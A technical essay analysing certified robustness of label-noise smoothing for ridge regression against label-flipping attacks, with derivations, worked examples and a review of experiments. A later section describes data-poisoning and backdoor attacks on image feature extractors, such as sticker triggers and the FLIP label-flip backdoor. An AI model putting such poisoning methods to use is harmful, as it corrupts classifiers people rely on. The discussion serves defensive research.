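#P-hardness rules out fast exact answers in the worst case but leaves room for approximations. Sampling is the obvious candidate, but as Li and Shi (2013), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Approximation Scheme for Approximating a Sum of Random Variables*, point out, estimating a very small probability to within a constant factor takes a number of samples that grows with its reciprocal. Deterministic methods avoid this. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes for Knapsack and Related Counting Problems using Branching Programs* (2010) and *A Deterministic Polynomial-time Approximation Scheme for Counting Knapsack Solutions* (2010) gave the first such algorithms for knapsack, with any desired relative error ε and a running time polynomial in n and 1/ε. *Faster Deterministic Approximation for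 Counting Knapsack* (2026) lowered the time to about n^2.4/ε^1.4.

Li and Shi's algorithm applies directly to votes under label noise because it allows bits with any bias. Its running time is n³/ε² times further factors, including the squared logarithm of the probability that every variable takes its smallest value. With noisy labels, that logarithm grows in proportion to n, so the running time is closer to n⁵. For 13,007 training examples, n³ alone is 2.2 trillion, and the defender would have to repeat the work for every test input.

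Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a far faster algorithm in *Approximately Counting Knapsack Solutions in Almost Linear Time*, but it is randomized and succeeds with probability at least two thirds. Repeating it lowers the chance of failure, but not to zero, so a certificate built on it would again hold only with high probability.

A simpler way to get a sharper deterministic bound than Chernoff's is to round the label weights to a fine grid, always in the direction that favours the losing class, and then use dynamic programming. The standard dynamic program builds up a table of counts item by item, and the defender would carry probabilities through the table instead. Chen and colleagues report that the standard program takes about n × T steps for n items with whole-number weights and a limit of T. Keeping the total rounding error below 0.01 for 13,007 examples needs roughly 650,000 grid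 points up to the threshold, and so at least eight billion steps per test input. That is feasible for one important decision but slow for a whole test set.

The Chernoff bound needs only n terms for each trial value of t, and it works just as well for a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ as for one of 10⁻⁴. Errors in the bound have little effect on the radius, which depends on the logarithm of the probability. In the example with 100 "spam" labels, the exact share of dissenting votes is about 2 in 100 billion, so the bound is almost ten times too large, but using the exact value would only raise the certified radius from 12 flips to 13. Chen and colleagues start from the same exponential factor and show that, for fair bits, a suitable t gives a value at most 5n times the true count.

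### More than two classes

With K classes, each label becomes a row of K entries, with a 1 for the example's class and 0 elsewhere. Ridge regression fits each column separately. All columns use the same features, so they share the same label weights αⱼ, and the score of a class is the sum of αⱼ over the training examples j with that label. The base classifier votes for the class with the highest score.

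No fixed threshold decides this vote, so Rosenfeld and colleagues compare classes in pairs. In the difference between the scores of classes a and b, training example j contributes αⱼ if its noisy label is a, −αⱼ if it is b, and zero otherwise. Under the K-class noise, the probabilities are:

| Observed label | Contributes αⱼ | Contributes 0 | Contributes −αⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 − q | q(K − 2)/(K − 1) | q/(K − 1) |
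| b | q/(K − 1) | q(K − 2)/(K − 1) | 1 − q |
| any other | q/(K − 1) | 1 − 2q/(K − 1) | q/(K − 1) |

The Chernoff argument goes through as before, with three terms in each factor instead of two and no t/2, since class b overtakes class a when the difference falls below zero. The result is a bound on the share of relabellings that score b above a. Each class has a worst opponent, the one with the largest such bound, and the algorithm returns the class whose worst bound is smallest. With p equal to 1 minus that bound, dividing the KL threshold by the K-class divergence per flip gives the certificate

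r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − Kq/(K − 1)) log((1 − q)(K − 1)/q)).

Mohgaonkar and colleagues restate this prediction rule for K classes but give the radius formula for two classes, which allows more flipped labels than the derivation supports.

The average difference between the scores of a and b under the noise is 1 − Kq/(K − 1) times their difference without it. When q is below (K − 1)/K, the noise therefore shrinks every gap by the same factor and keeps the average scores in the same order. For a fixed λ, the pairwise rule selects the same class as ordinary ridge regression. A defender with ten classes can therefore compare that class with the other nine and skip the remaining 36 pairs.

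Rosenfeld and colleagues define the smoothed classifier as returning the class with the most votes, but their pairwise bounds show only that one class beats each rival under a majority of relabellings. Voting theorists call such a class a Condorcet winner, and it can lose the overall vote. Suppose three classes are ranked b, a, c under 40% of relabellings and c, a, b under 35%, and a is ranked first under the other 25%. Class a then beats b under 60% of relabellings and beats c under 65%, but b wins the vote because it has the most first places.

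The published radius is therefore valid for a classifier that returns the head-to-head winner. To get a guarantee about vote share, the defender can add up the pairwise bounds for all K − 1 rivals. Any relabelling that does not vote for a scores some rival at least as high as a, so the sum is an upper bound on the share of votes against a. If the sum is below one half, a wins under both definitions. With ten classes, the sum is at most nine times the largest bound. At a noise rate of 0.1, a ninefold increase in a small probability lowers the radius by about 0.3 before rounding, so the stronger guarantee reduces the rounded radius by at most one flip.

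### Running cost and numerical precision

An ordinary linear classifier with 50 features needs 50 multiplications for a prediction and can discard its training data after training, whereas Algorithm 1 has to keep the matrix M and the labels. On the ones and sevens, computing α for one test image takes 13,007 × 50, or about 650,000, multiplications, and each Newton step adds another 13,007 terms. The extra computation grows in proportion to the number of training examples, but it is small compared with running a deep feature extractor. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that, on most of their datasets, the running time was not discernibly different from the time a neural network takes to classify an input.

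CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, requires more computation. With 50,000 training images and 128 features, computing α takes 6.4 million multiplications per test image, and a Newton step for all 45 pairs of classes involves 2.25 million terms. Each test image and each pair can be processed separately, so the work divides easily among many processors.

At low noise rates, precision becomes a bigger obstacle than speed. The earlier result on Dogfish, the dataset of dogs and fish, certified 50 flips at a noise rate of 0.0001. By the KL formula, this requires showing that the dissenting share is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰¹, but the smallest positive numbers in standard double-precision arithmetic are around 10⁻³²⁴. Rounding causes errors well before that limit, because 1 − B rounds to exactly 1 once B is below about 10⁻¹⁶. The radius formula then contains the logarithm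 of zero, and a program that doesn't handle this case would report an infinite radius.

Rosenfeld and colleagues used a library for high-precision arithmetic. They found that the precision needed for useful bounds grew extremely fast when the noise rate fell below 0.0001, and that the minimization soon required too much computation.

Much of this difficulty seems avoidable. The radius depends on log B, which is the minimum of L. In the Dogfish example it is about −922, which standard arithmetic handles easily. A program can compute each logarithm in L by factoring out the larger of its two terms, and it never has to compute B or 1 − p directly. It doesn't need to find t\* exactly either. Any t with the right sign gives a valid bound, so stopping Newton's method early can only lose certified flips. Rounding errors in the sum can produce a false certificate, so the program should add a small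 safety margin to L before converting it into a radius.

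## What the certificate covers and how much it gives away

Algorithm 1 returns class 1 when the average score over relabellings,

(1 − 2q)Σαᵢyᵢ + qΣαᵢ,

exceeds one half. This rule involves no vote. It compares a weighted sum of the labels, plus a constant, with a threshold, so the returned prediction is itself linear in the labels. For such a rule, a defender can find the true smallest attack by sorting a list of numbers. Comparing that exact radius with the published one shows how many flips the smoothing certificate misses.

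### When the program and the vote disagree

The majority vote can pick a different class from the average score because it depends on how often the score crosses the threshold, not on how far. Suppose a spam filter has five training emails, one labelled "spam" with a weight of 0.36 and four labelled "not spam" with weights of 0.16 each. At a noise rate of 0.4, the average score is 0.472, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the program returns "not spam". But a relabelling gives "spam" if the heavy email and at least one light email carry that label, or if all four light ones do. This happens 53% of the time, so the majority vote is "spam".

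The Chernoff bound on the share of votes against "not spam" can't be below the true share of 53%, so the program certifies zero flips here. The two rules should also rarely disagree in practice. When thousands of labels have small weights of similar size, the noisy score roughly follows a bell curve, so its average and median are nearly equal, and the rules can differ only when the vote is almost tied.

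### Finding the exact radius by sorting

Suppose the program predicts class 1. Flipping label i from 1 to 0 lowers the average score by (1 − 2q)αᵢ, and flipping it from 0 to 1 raises the average by the same amount. The harm of a flip, hᵢ, is the amount by which it lowers the average score, so hᵢ is negative if the flip helps the prediction. The slack is the distance between the average score and one half.

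The smallest successful attack flips labels in order of harm, largest first, until the total harm exceeds the slack. If this takes k flips, the exact radius is k − 1. If all the positive harms together do not exceed the slack, no number of flips can change the prediction. For class 0, the same procedure works with the signs reversed.

The proof relies on the fact that flipping one label has the same effect whatever happens to the others. A set of r flips therefore lowers the average by the sum of its r harms, and this sum is largest for the r most harmful labels. If flipping those leaves the prediction unchanged, so does flipping any other r labels.

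Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps, and adding up the harms takes at most n more. For the 13,007 handwritten ones and sevens, sorting takes about 180,000 comparisons per test image, fewer than the 650,000 multiplications that Algorithm 1 needs for the label weights. The defender also learns which labels the smallest attack would flip and can check them.

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022) published this procedure for least squares in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, and credited the 2020 paper with the observation that the predictions are linear in the labels. They certified 1,000 test images of ones and sevens in about 25 seconds on a laptop. Their version also lets the defender specify which labels could be wrong, and in which direction. For instance, if only user reports can be false, the defender sorts only those.

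Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove the same result for kernel rules, which weight each training label by the similarity between its example and the test input, and use it to certify very wide neural networks. They also handle more than two classes. For each rival of the winning class, the defender sorts the labels by how much the best change to each would narrow the gap between the two classes' scores. For instance, moving a positively weighted example from the winner to the rival narrows the gap by twice the label weight. The exact radius is one less than the smallest number of changes that lets any rival overtake the winner. A third class may overtake both along the way, but the attack has then already succeeded, and the calculation for that class gives an attack that needs no more changes.

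### Eleven labels, four answers

A small example shows where the smoothing certificate undercounts the label flips a prediction can withstand. There are 11 training examples, each with a label weight of 1/11. Ten of them are labelled 1, and the noise rate is 0.1. A base classifier votes for class 1 if at least six of its 11 noisy labels are 1.

The Chernoff bound puts the share of votes for class 0 at no more than 1.58%. The KL formula requires a share of 0.75% or less to certify even one flip, so Algorithm 1 certifies none. The tight bound requires 5.6% or less for one flip and 0.62% or less for two, so it certifies one flip from the same Chernoff value. The true share is 0.149%, which is low enough for the tight bound to certify two flips.

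Sorting is trivial here because every label that supports the prediction has the same harm. The average score of 0.827 leaves a slack of 0.327, and each flip reduces that slack by 0.073. The prediction stays at class 1 after four flips and changes on the fifth.

| Calculation | Largest share of votes for class 0 | Certified flips |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff bound, KL formula | 1.58% | 0 |
| Chernoff bound, tight bound | 1.58% | 1 |
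| Exact vote share, tight bound | 0.149% | 2 |
| Sorting | not used | 4 |

The vote's exact radius is four, the same as that of the program's output. After four flips, six labels are 1 and five are 0, and class 1 still has 68% of the vote. The fifth flip reverses those numbers. The last row concerns the program's output and the others concern the vote, but since both have the same exact radius, this doesn't explain the difference between the rows.

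The certificate falls two flips short because it uses only the vote share. A different classifier might vote for class 0 only when three particular labels are all 0. If the observed labels are all 1, noise produces this combination with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%, so the vote is even more lopsided than in the example. Yet an attacker who flips those three labels raises the probability to 0.9³, or 73%, and overturns the majority. A certificate that relies only on the vote share has to allow for this classifier. The weights of 1/11 rule it out, but the black-box bound does not use them.

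Noise on test inputs does not cause this loss when the classifier is linear. Cohen and colleagues point out that a linear classifier can always be attacked successfully just beyond the radius that Gaussian smoothing certifies. Its flat boundary makes it the worst case. For label noise, the worst-case classifier depends only on the attacked labels, whereas a ridge regression score usually spreads its weight over many labels.

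### The published radius is at most half the exact one

The loss in the example reflects a general limit. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, changing the program's output takes a KL divergence of at least log(1/B), where B is the Chernoff bound. If D is the divergence per flip, the output is safe against any number of flips below

log(1/B) / D.

The KL formula certifies at most log(1/(4B(1 − B))) / (2D) flips, which is less than half as many as the improved formula certifies whenever B is below one half. A defender can therefore double any radius that Algorithm 1 computes, if the label weights are fixed and the guarantee applies to the class the program returns. For example, a prediction with a computed radius of 50 withstands at least 100 flips. In the example with 11 labels, the improved formula gives 2.36, so it certifies two flips, while Algorithm 1 certified none.

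When the noise rate q is very low, the smoothing calculation approximates the size of the smallest successful attack. If that attack has k flips, noise can overturn the prediction only by flipping at least k labels at once, which has probability roughly proportional to qᵏ. The likelihood-ratio bound in effect divides the logarithm of this probability by log q. The result approaches k as q approaches zero, so the certificate approaches the exact radius of k − 1. The KL formula divides by twice as much, so its certificate approaches only k/2.

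The Chernoff bound gives nearly the same limit as the exact vote share, but it replaces k with the number of flips needed when the last flip can be fractional. In the example with 11 labels, that number is 4.5. At a noise rate of 10⁻⁷ in that example, the Chernoff and likelihood-ratio bounds together certify all four flips, while the KL formula certifies one. For the same label weights, sorting gives the limiting answer without high-precision arithmetic.

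### The attack on the defended classifier

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested how conservative their certificate is by attacking their own classifier. They flipped labels in order of how far each would push the score towards the wrong class, the same order that sorting uses. No attack with the same number of flips reduces the true vote share by more. When an attacker can flip either of two labels that both support the prediction, the choice affects only which one is more likely to be wrong after the noise, and the score falls further if that label has the larger weight.

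On the ones and sevens, accuracy under this attack was within 10 percentage points of certified accuracy, and the gap shrank at lower noise rates. The match was similarly close on Dogfish. They attribute the gap to the Chernoff bound and suggest also treating the attack results as an approximate lower bound on robustness, because an attack that specifically exploits the bound's looseness seems unlikely to exist. With fixed label weights, the strongest attack on the program's output is to make the most harmful flips, which can be found by sorting.

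The small gap is hard to reconcile with the KL formula. On Dogfish, with a noise rate of 0.0001, the paper reports certified accuracies of 71.5% at 50 flips and 51.7% at 100. If those radii came from the KL formula and the label weights were fixed, each radius could be doubled and still hold. At least 71.5% of the test images would then stay correctly classified under any attack of 100 flips, so the gap at 100 flips would be at least 19.8 points.

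The reported radii may have come from the tight bound, which approaches the exact radius at low noise. That would explain the pattern Rosenfeld and colleagues describe. Another possible explanation is that the label weights changed during the attack, making it more effective than the theory allows.

### A regularization parameter that depends on the labels

The label weights could change because Rosenfeld and colleagues set λ in proportion to σ̂², the estimated variance of the labels around an unregularized fit. An attack that makes the labels harder to fit therefore increases λ, which changes the weights even of labels the attacker did not flip.

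If the original variance on the ones and sevens is 0.02, flipping 1,000 of the 13,007 labels at random would raise it to about 0.085, making λ roughly four times as large. With labels coded as 0 and 1 and no separate constant in the fit, a very large λ pulls every score towards zero and therefore towards class 0. An attacker could exploit this by flipping labels that have almost no direct effect on the target but spoil the overall fit. Neither the smoothing certificate nor the sorting certificate covers this attack, because both hold α fixed. However, a larger λ can also protect a prediction.

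A defender can fix this by choosing λ without using the suspect labels. A label that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the defender could keep the published formula and replace σ̂² with 1/4. Meyer and colleagues define a learning algorithm to include any choice of settings made on a validation set split off from the training data, where an attacker might also have changed labels. But their closed-form solution assumes a fixed λ, so it doesn't cover such a choice.

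A defender who has to use suspect labels to choose among a few values of λ can still certify a prediction if all of those values give the same class. The defender uses sorting to compute the exact radius for each value and takes the smallest. No attack within that radius changes the prediction at any of the values, so the certificate holds however the attack affects the choice of λ.

### What smoothing still adds

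For a classifier that is linear in the labels, with λ fixed, smoothing adds nothing to the certificate of the returned prediction. Sorting gives a larger or equal radius and costs less. Smoothing can still change the prediction itself, however. Write s for the ridge score without noise and A for the sum of the label weights. The average score minus one half equals

(1 − 2q)(s − A/2) + (A − 1)/2.

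The second term doesn't depend on the labels, so no attack can change it. As the noise rate rises, the first term shrinks and the second gains influence. At a noise rate of 0.475, the first term has an eighth of the weight it has at 0.3. If A is below 1, the second term favours class 0, and the smoothed classifier gradually stops depending on the labels.

This probably explains part of the trade-off on the ones and sevens, where more noise lowered certified accuracy at one flip but raised it at 2,000. Some of the robustness at 2,000 flips would then come from the same source as the constant classifier's. If the defender codes the labels as −1 and 1 and uses a threshold of zero, the second term disappears. The program then returns the same prediction and the same exact radius as ordinary ridge regression at every noise rate below one half.

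Stronger regularization trades accuracy for robustness more directly. On the ones and sevens, Meyer and colleagues first chose the regularization strength λ for the best accuracy, and calculated that 60.8% of test predictions would stay the same under any flips of up to 2% of the training labels, about 260. A larger λ raised this to 94.1% but lowered accuracy by two percentage points. These figures include incorrect predictions that stay the same, so they are not certified accuracies. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that ridge regression without the regularization penalty was almost 100% accurate on this task but had much smaller certified radii.

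The Chernoff bound remains useful for random errors because it limits the probability that a base classifier's vote changes when each label is flipped independently with probability q. Sorting covers only the worst case. This probability may matter more to a defender who worries more about careless annotators than attackers.

Smoothing also applies to learning rules that sorting can't handle. Sorting requires each label to have a fixed effect, but in logistic regression the effect of one flip depends on the other labels. Meyer and colleagues found the smallest attacks on ridge regression for 100 test images of ones and sevens. The same flips changed only 18% of the predictions when used against logistic regression, while attacks that flipped 4% of the labels changed 94% of the predictions. The exact radius for logistic regression therefore can't be inferred from the one for ridge regression,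 even on the same data. The smoothing inequalities hold for both, but for logistic regression a defender has to bound the vote share without the sum over labels that made the Chernoff calculation possible.

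## What the 2020 experiments found, and what the features contributed

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested Algorithm 1 on five classification tasks and obtained the features differently for each. For the handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network on the other eight digits and used its 50 features. The ten-digit task left no other digits to train on, so they used 30 components from independent component analysis, which finds recurring patterns in images without using labels. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, they used SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. They then reduced these to 128 features with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the combinations of features that vary most.

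For Dogfish, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet after removing every dog and fish image, and again applied PCA. The fifth task was to tell positive from negative film reviews on IMDB. Each review's features were the average of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that the Word2Vec model had learned for each word from Google News.

The table gives certified accuracy for each task at the noise rate that did best against 100 flips.

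| Task | Training examples | Noise rate | 1 flip | 100 flips | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ones and sevens | 13,007 | 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% | 50% |
| MNIST, ten digits | 60,000 | 0.0125 | 56.9% | 52.1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.012 | 71.8% | 62.3% | 10% |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.0001 | 89.5% | 51.7% | 50% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 0.01 | 62.7% | 53.9% | 50% |

A hundred flips is 5.6% of the labels in Dogfish but only 0.2% of those in CIFAR-10, so the Dogfish result is better than it looks from the number of flips alone.

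On CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues report 50% certified accuracy up to 175 flips and better than chance up to 427. They give the noise rate as 0.12, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.012. In their appendix, a rate of 0.1 gives 53.8% at 100 flips and 30.2% at 200, so linear interpolation gives about 36% at 175. The same calculation for a rate of 0.012 gives 49%, close to the reported 50%.

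The IMDB figures are the weakest and the least reliable. The paper's text describes lower noise as better, but in the appendix a noise rate of 0.1 beats 0.01 at every attack size up to 50 flips, with 75.9% against 62.7% at one flip. The percentages for the 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05 rates are all multiples of 1/102, 1/143 and 1/262 respectively, which suggests that these rows cover only 102, 143 and 262 of the 25,000 test reviews. With 102 reviews, the standard error is about five percentage points. The 0.01 rate is clearly ahead only from 200 flips upwards, where both rates do worse than the constant classifier.

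### The undefended models

Rosenfeld and colleagues also attacked undefended classifiers for the ones and sevens and for Dogfish. These were convolutional networks with every layer frozen except the last, which amounts to logistic regression on frozen features. For each test image, they estimated how much flipping each training label would raise the loss on that image. They then flipped the most influential labels first and counted the flips until the prediction changed. On the digits, they also tried flipping the labels of the training images closest to the test image, and kept whichever attack needed fewer flips.

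| Task and number of flips | Undefended accuracy, at most | Certified accuracy, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Ones and sevens, 100 | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| Ones and sevens, 500 | 46.7% | 74.7% |
| Ones and sevens, 1,000 | 15.0% | 57.3% |
| Dogfish, 1 | 93.7% | 89.5% |
| Dogfish, 10 | 29.3% | 86.7% |
| Dogfish, 25 | 0.5% | 80.8% |

The undefended figures are upper bounds on robustness, because a successful attack proves that a prediction can change, and a better attack might need fewer flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues call their attacks "quite rudimentary". The certified figures are lower bounds that hold against every attack, leaving aside the problem that λ depended on the labels. The defended classifier is provably more robust only where its lower bound exceeds the undefended model's upper bound. On the ones and sevens, that is true at 500 flips but not at 100.

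On Dogfish, the attack could change more than 99% of the undefended model's predictions with 23 flips or fewer. At a noise rate of 0.0001, the defended classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 488 of the 600 test images (81.3%).

The added robustness probably comes mostly from the features and the regularized fit, while the smoothing calculation proves that it exists but adds little to it. The two Dogfish models used different feature extractors, and one used logistic regression while the other used regularized least squares. At a noise rate of 0.0001, Algorithm 1 also returns nearly the same predictions as ordinary ridge regression.

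### Why the best noise rates differ so much

The best noise rate was 0.0001 on Dogfish but 0.475 on the ones and sevens at 1,000 flips or more. On Dogfish, ten well-chosen flips overturn most of the undefended model's predictions, and a noise rate of 0.4 would change about 720 of the 1,800 labels. The base classifiers would then vote almost at random, and the margin would be too small to certify much.

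The choice of rates to test also matters. The lowest rate in the appendix for the ones and sevens, 0.3, gave the best results up to 500 flips. The lowest rate for CIFAR-10 also gave the best results at every attack size, and the lowest for Dogfish did so from ten flips upwards. A rate below 0.3 might therefore have done even better on the ones and sevens.

The spam filter that averages 100 labels, all marked "spam", shows why this is plausible. Algorithm 1 certifies 4 flips for it at a noise rate of 0.4, 12 at 0.2 and 21 at 0.0001, while the exact radius is 50. The prediction is equally robust in all three cases, but the certified number is closer to the exact radius when the noise is low. But certifying 2,000 flips at a rate of 0.0001 requires a dissenting share of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, which would have been difficult to handle with the team's high-precision software.

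On the ones and sevens, heavy noise did work best against very large attacks, probably in part because it makes a two-class smoothed classifier behave more like a constant classifier. This effect is absent with ten classes. On the ten digits, the highest of the three reported noise rates was still best from 300 flips upwards, but by no more than about three percentage points.

### Regularization and the loss of clean accuracy

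On the ones and sevens, the certified classifier had an ordinary accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for the undefended network. Much of this loss seems to come from regularization, since the unregularized fit was almost 100% accurate. But regularization also raised certified accuracy at nearly every attack size.

Regularization does this by shrinking the largest label weights. Suppose a combination of features varies little across the training set, with a singular value s (a measure of its total variation) of 0.1. To compute the label weights, the unregularized fit multiplies a test input's component in that direction by 1/s, or 10. Ridge regression multiplies it by s/(s² + λ) instead, which is about 0.099 when λ is 1. For a direction with a singular value of 10, the factor only falls from 0.1 to 0.099. Regularization therefore removes most of the labels' influence through rare or noisy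 patterns and barely changes their influence through common ones.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues found the same dependence in kernel regression on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. A few flipped labels could easily change the predictions of a weakly regularized classifier, even with many training examples. Regularization made little difference in Rosenfeld and colleagues' multi-class experiments, and they suggest that their formula for λ may have estimated the label noise badly.

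Clean accuracy was far lower on the ten-digit task. Certified accuracy at one flip was at most 57.1% at any noise rate, and clean accuracy was probably not much higher. At a noise rate of 0.0125, certifying a prediction against one flip requires a dissenting share below about 6 in 10 million, and certifying it against ten requires a share below about 10⁻⁵⁷. Only four of the 10,000 test images met the first requirement but not the second, so probably few correct predictions narrowly missed the first.

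This loss comes from the 30 features and the linear fit, not from label noise, because with ten classes and a fixed λ, the smoothed classifier makes the same predictions as ridge regression. For comparison, Schuller and Ganacim (2026), in *Dataset Pruning from First Principles*, trained a deep network on a random 1% of MNIST (600 digits) and reached 92.4% accuracy. With 30% of the data, they reached 99.5%.

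### What the defender has to trust

None of the five extractors used the labels under attack, but two used other labels. The extractor for the digits one and seven learned from the labels of the other eight digits, and the Dogfish extractor learned from the rest of ImageNet. The defender has to trust those labels completely, because the certificate doesn't cover errors in them, even if the same careless or hostile annotators supplied both sets.

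An extractor that uses no labels avoids this problem but depends on the inputs being trustworthy. Rosenfeld points out that a label-flipping attack can't modify the inputs, so the defender can safely learn features from them. Mohgaonkar and colleagues likewise treat the unlabelled data as trustworthy. This trust follows from the threat model, but it is a strong assumption for data from the open web, where whoever supplies the label often supplies the image too.

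The training set also has to be large enough to learn features from. Dogfish's 1,800 images were too few for deep unsupervised learning, so Rosenfeld and colleagues tried simpler features learned from patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Certified accuracy with these was reasonable, but lower than with features from the pre-trained ResNet-50.

Later work measured how much damage corrupted labels can do to features. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. Flipping 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels makes a deep network assign 99.7% of the images in one class to the attacker's chosen class when those images contain a certain pattern. Dey and Islam then looked for the flipped labels with a simple test that marks an example as suspicious if its nearest neighbours have different labels.

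In a version of the attack that relabels dogs as cats, they ran this test on three sets of features and measured how often a flipped label looked more suspicious than an unflipped one. Guessing would give 50%. With features from the network trained on the poisoned labels, the result was 54.6%. It was 96.7% with frozen features from DINOv2, an image network trained without CIFAR-10 labels, and 99.5% with features from a network with the same architecture as the first, but trained on clean labels. Training on the flipped labels had moved the features of the mislabelled dogs towards those of the cats, which hid the errors.

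Freezing the features prevents an attacker from changing them in this way, but flipped labels can still do harm. FLIP's 1,500 flips are also more than three times the largest number of flips at which the 2020 classifier's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was better than chance.

### A poisoned extractor

The certificate remains mathematically true if someone has tampered with the extractor, but it can then give false confidence. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor that gives any photograph with a certain sticker the features of a typical fish. A classifier trained on correct labels will call a dog with that sticker a fish. The certified radius will be as large as for a real fish, because the same labels support the prediction, so it can't be used to detect the tampering.

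*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) describes one such attack. The attacker adds a small set of poisoned images to an encoder's unlabelled training data, so that classifiers later built on the encoder assign images containing a trigger to a chosen class. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's architecture or training settings. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) lists other attacks on encoders, including BadEncoder, which changes the network's parameters directly.

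Today's extractors are more exposed than the small networks of 2020, because developers train them on far more data from strangers. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) makes this point about vision encoders trained on internet-scale data. Some of the strongest extractors also learn from the text that accompanies images, which works much like labels. A defender who downloads an extractor therefore has to trust its developer and its training data, as well as assume a limit on flipped labels.

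### Linear classifiers on current features

This kind of certificate still requires a classifier that is linear in the labels, but on common photographs that requirement now lowers accuracy very little. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network with 7 billion parameters that learns from images alone. A linear classifier on its frozen features is 99.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, 96.0% on CIFAR-100 and 88.4% on ImageNet. The best supervised result the paper lists for ImageNet is 89.5%, under a slightly different test procedure. The 2020 classifier certified 71.8% on CIFAR-10 at one flip.

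Smaller feature extractors give lower accuracy. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports 83.6% on ImageNet for a linear classifier on features from a much smaller version of DINOv3.

The features for film reviews have also improved. Rosenfeld and colleagues expected a better text representation to bring large gains on IMDB, since their averaged word vectors gave an ordinary accuracy of only 79%. Schuller and Ganacim reached about 94.5% with frozen features from the language model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, using 5% of the training reviews. Their classifier was a small neural network, so the 2020 algorithm doesn't apply to it directly. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) found that small classifiers that take a frozen language model's internal states as input were competitive on IMDB with networks trained for the task.

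Frozen features lose much more accuracy when the images differ from those the extractor learned from. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trained simple classifiers on features from one frozen vision network and got 94.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 2.1% on RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells. DINOv3's features give 87.5% on traffic signs, against 94.8% for another network that also learned from text. On chest X-rays, *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) found that frozen features from the largest DINOv3 model, with a small nonlinear classifier, performed worse than smaller networks trained end to end.

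Specialized extractors don't always solve this problem. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) compared a version of DINOv3 trained on satellite images with one trained on web images. On a set of satellite scenes, a linear classifier was 10.6 points less accurate with the satellite version's features than with the web version's, even with the best choice of features. Choosing the wrong output of the satellite network lowered accuracy by another 12.2 points. The defender also has to make such choices without using the suspect labels, because an attacker could use those labels to influence the choices.

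Better features can increase both clean accuracy and the certified radius, though high clean accuracy doesn't guarantee a large radius. An ideal extractor would give all 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class the same features, and give each class different features. A lightly regularized least-squares fit would then predict the most common label among those 5,000 images, so changing the prediction would take about 2,500 flips. The 2020 classifier reached 50% certified accuracy at only 175 flips.

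Using more features can also reduce robustness. In a two-class fit, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, r flips can change the score by at most √(r Σαᵢ²), where αᵢ is the weight on label i. A successful attack therefore needs at least (slack)²/Σαᵢ² flips. With k features, n examples and no regularization, Σαᵢ² averages k/n over the training inputs. DINOv3 produces 4,096 features, 32 times as many as the 128 used for CIFAR-10 in 2020. For the same slack and number of examples, this lower bound would be 32 times smaller, unless the defender used PCA or stronger regularization.

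## Why the derivation fails for a trained network

For deep classifiers, Rosenfeld and colleagues write, a defender cannot compute the vote share exactly and has to estimate it by sampling. That is true, but it does not separate networks from ridge regression, whose exact vote share is also too hard to compute. What ridge regression has, and a trained network lacks, is a cheap and reliable upper bound on the dissenting votes. The reasoning behind this difference has four steps:

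1. The Chernoff calculation needs a score that is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that no label affects.
2. It also needs noise that flips each label independently, so that an average over 2ⁿ relabellings becomes a product of n factors.
3. If either condition fails, the defender has to estimate the vote share by training many models on noisy labels.
4. Those models have to agree almost unanimously, or the estimate certifies hardly any flips.

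The derivation fails for a trained network because the network's output is not linear in the training labels. The flips are still independent, because the defender chooses the noise, but without linearity their independence no longer simplifies the average.

### Linear classifiers that fail and curved ones that pass

The 2020 method's calculation generally does not work for logistic regression or support vector machines, even though both are linear classifiers in the usual sense, with a flat boundary between the classes. The method is therefore narrower than people suggest when they summarize it, as they often do, as one for linear classifiers.

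Logistic regression converts a score into a probability with an S-shaped curve and picks the coefficients that best explain the observed labels. With a ridge penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared coefficients, the fitted score of a test input x satisfies

score = (1/λ) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) h(xᵢ)·h(x),

where pᵢ is the fitted probability that training example i belongs to class 1. This looks like a weighted sum of labels, but every pᵢ comes from the fit and so depends on all the labels at once. Suppose ten training examples have identical features and there is no penalty. The fitted score is then the logarithm of the number of 1s divided by the number of 0s. Going from five 1s to six adds 0.41 to the score, and going from eight to nine adds 0.81, so a label has no fixed weight.

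The Chernoff bound still applies to the decision when the model has a single feature and no separate constant. The fitted coefficient is then positive exactly when Σ(yᵢ − ½)h(xᵢ) is positive, so the decision is a weighted vote among the labels even though the score is not. With two or more features, this equivalence generally fails.

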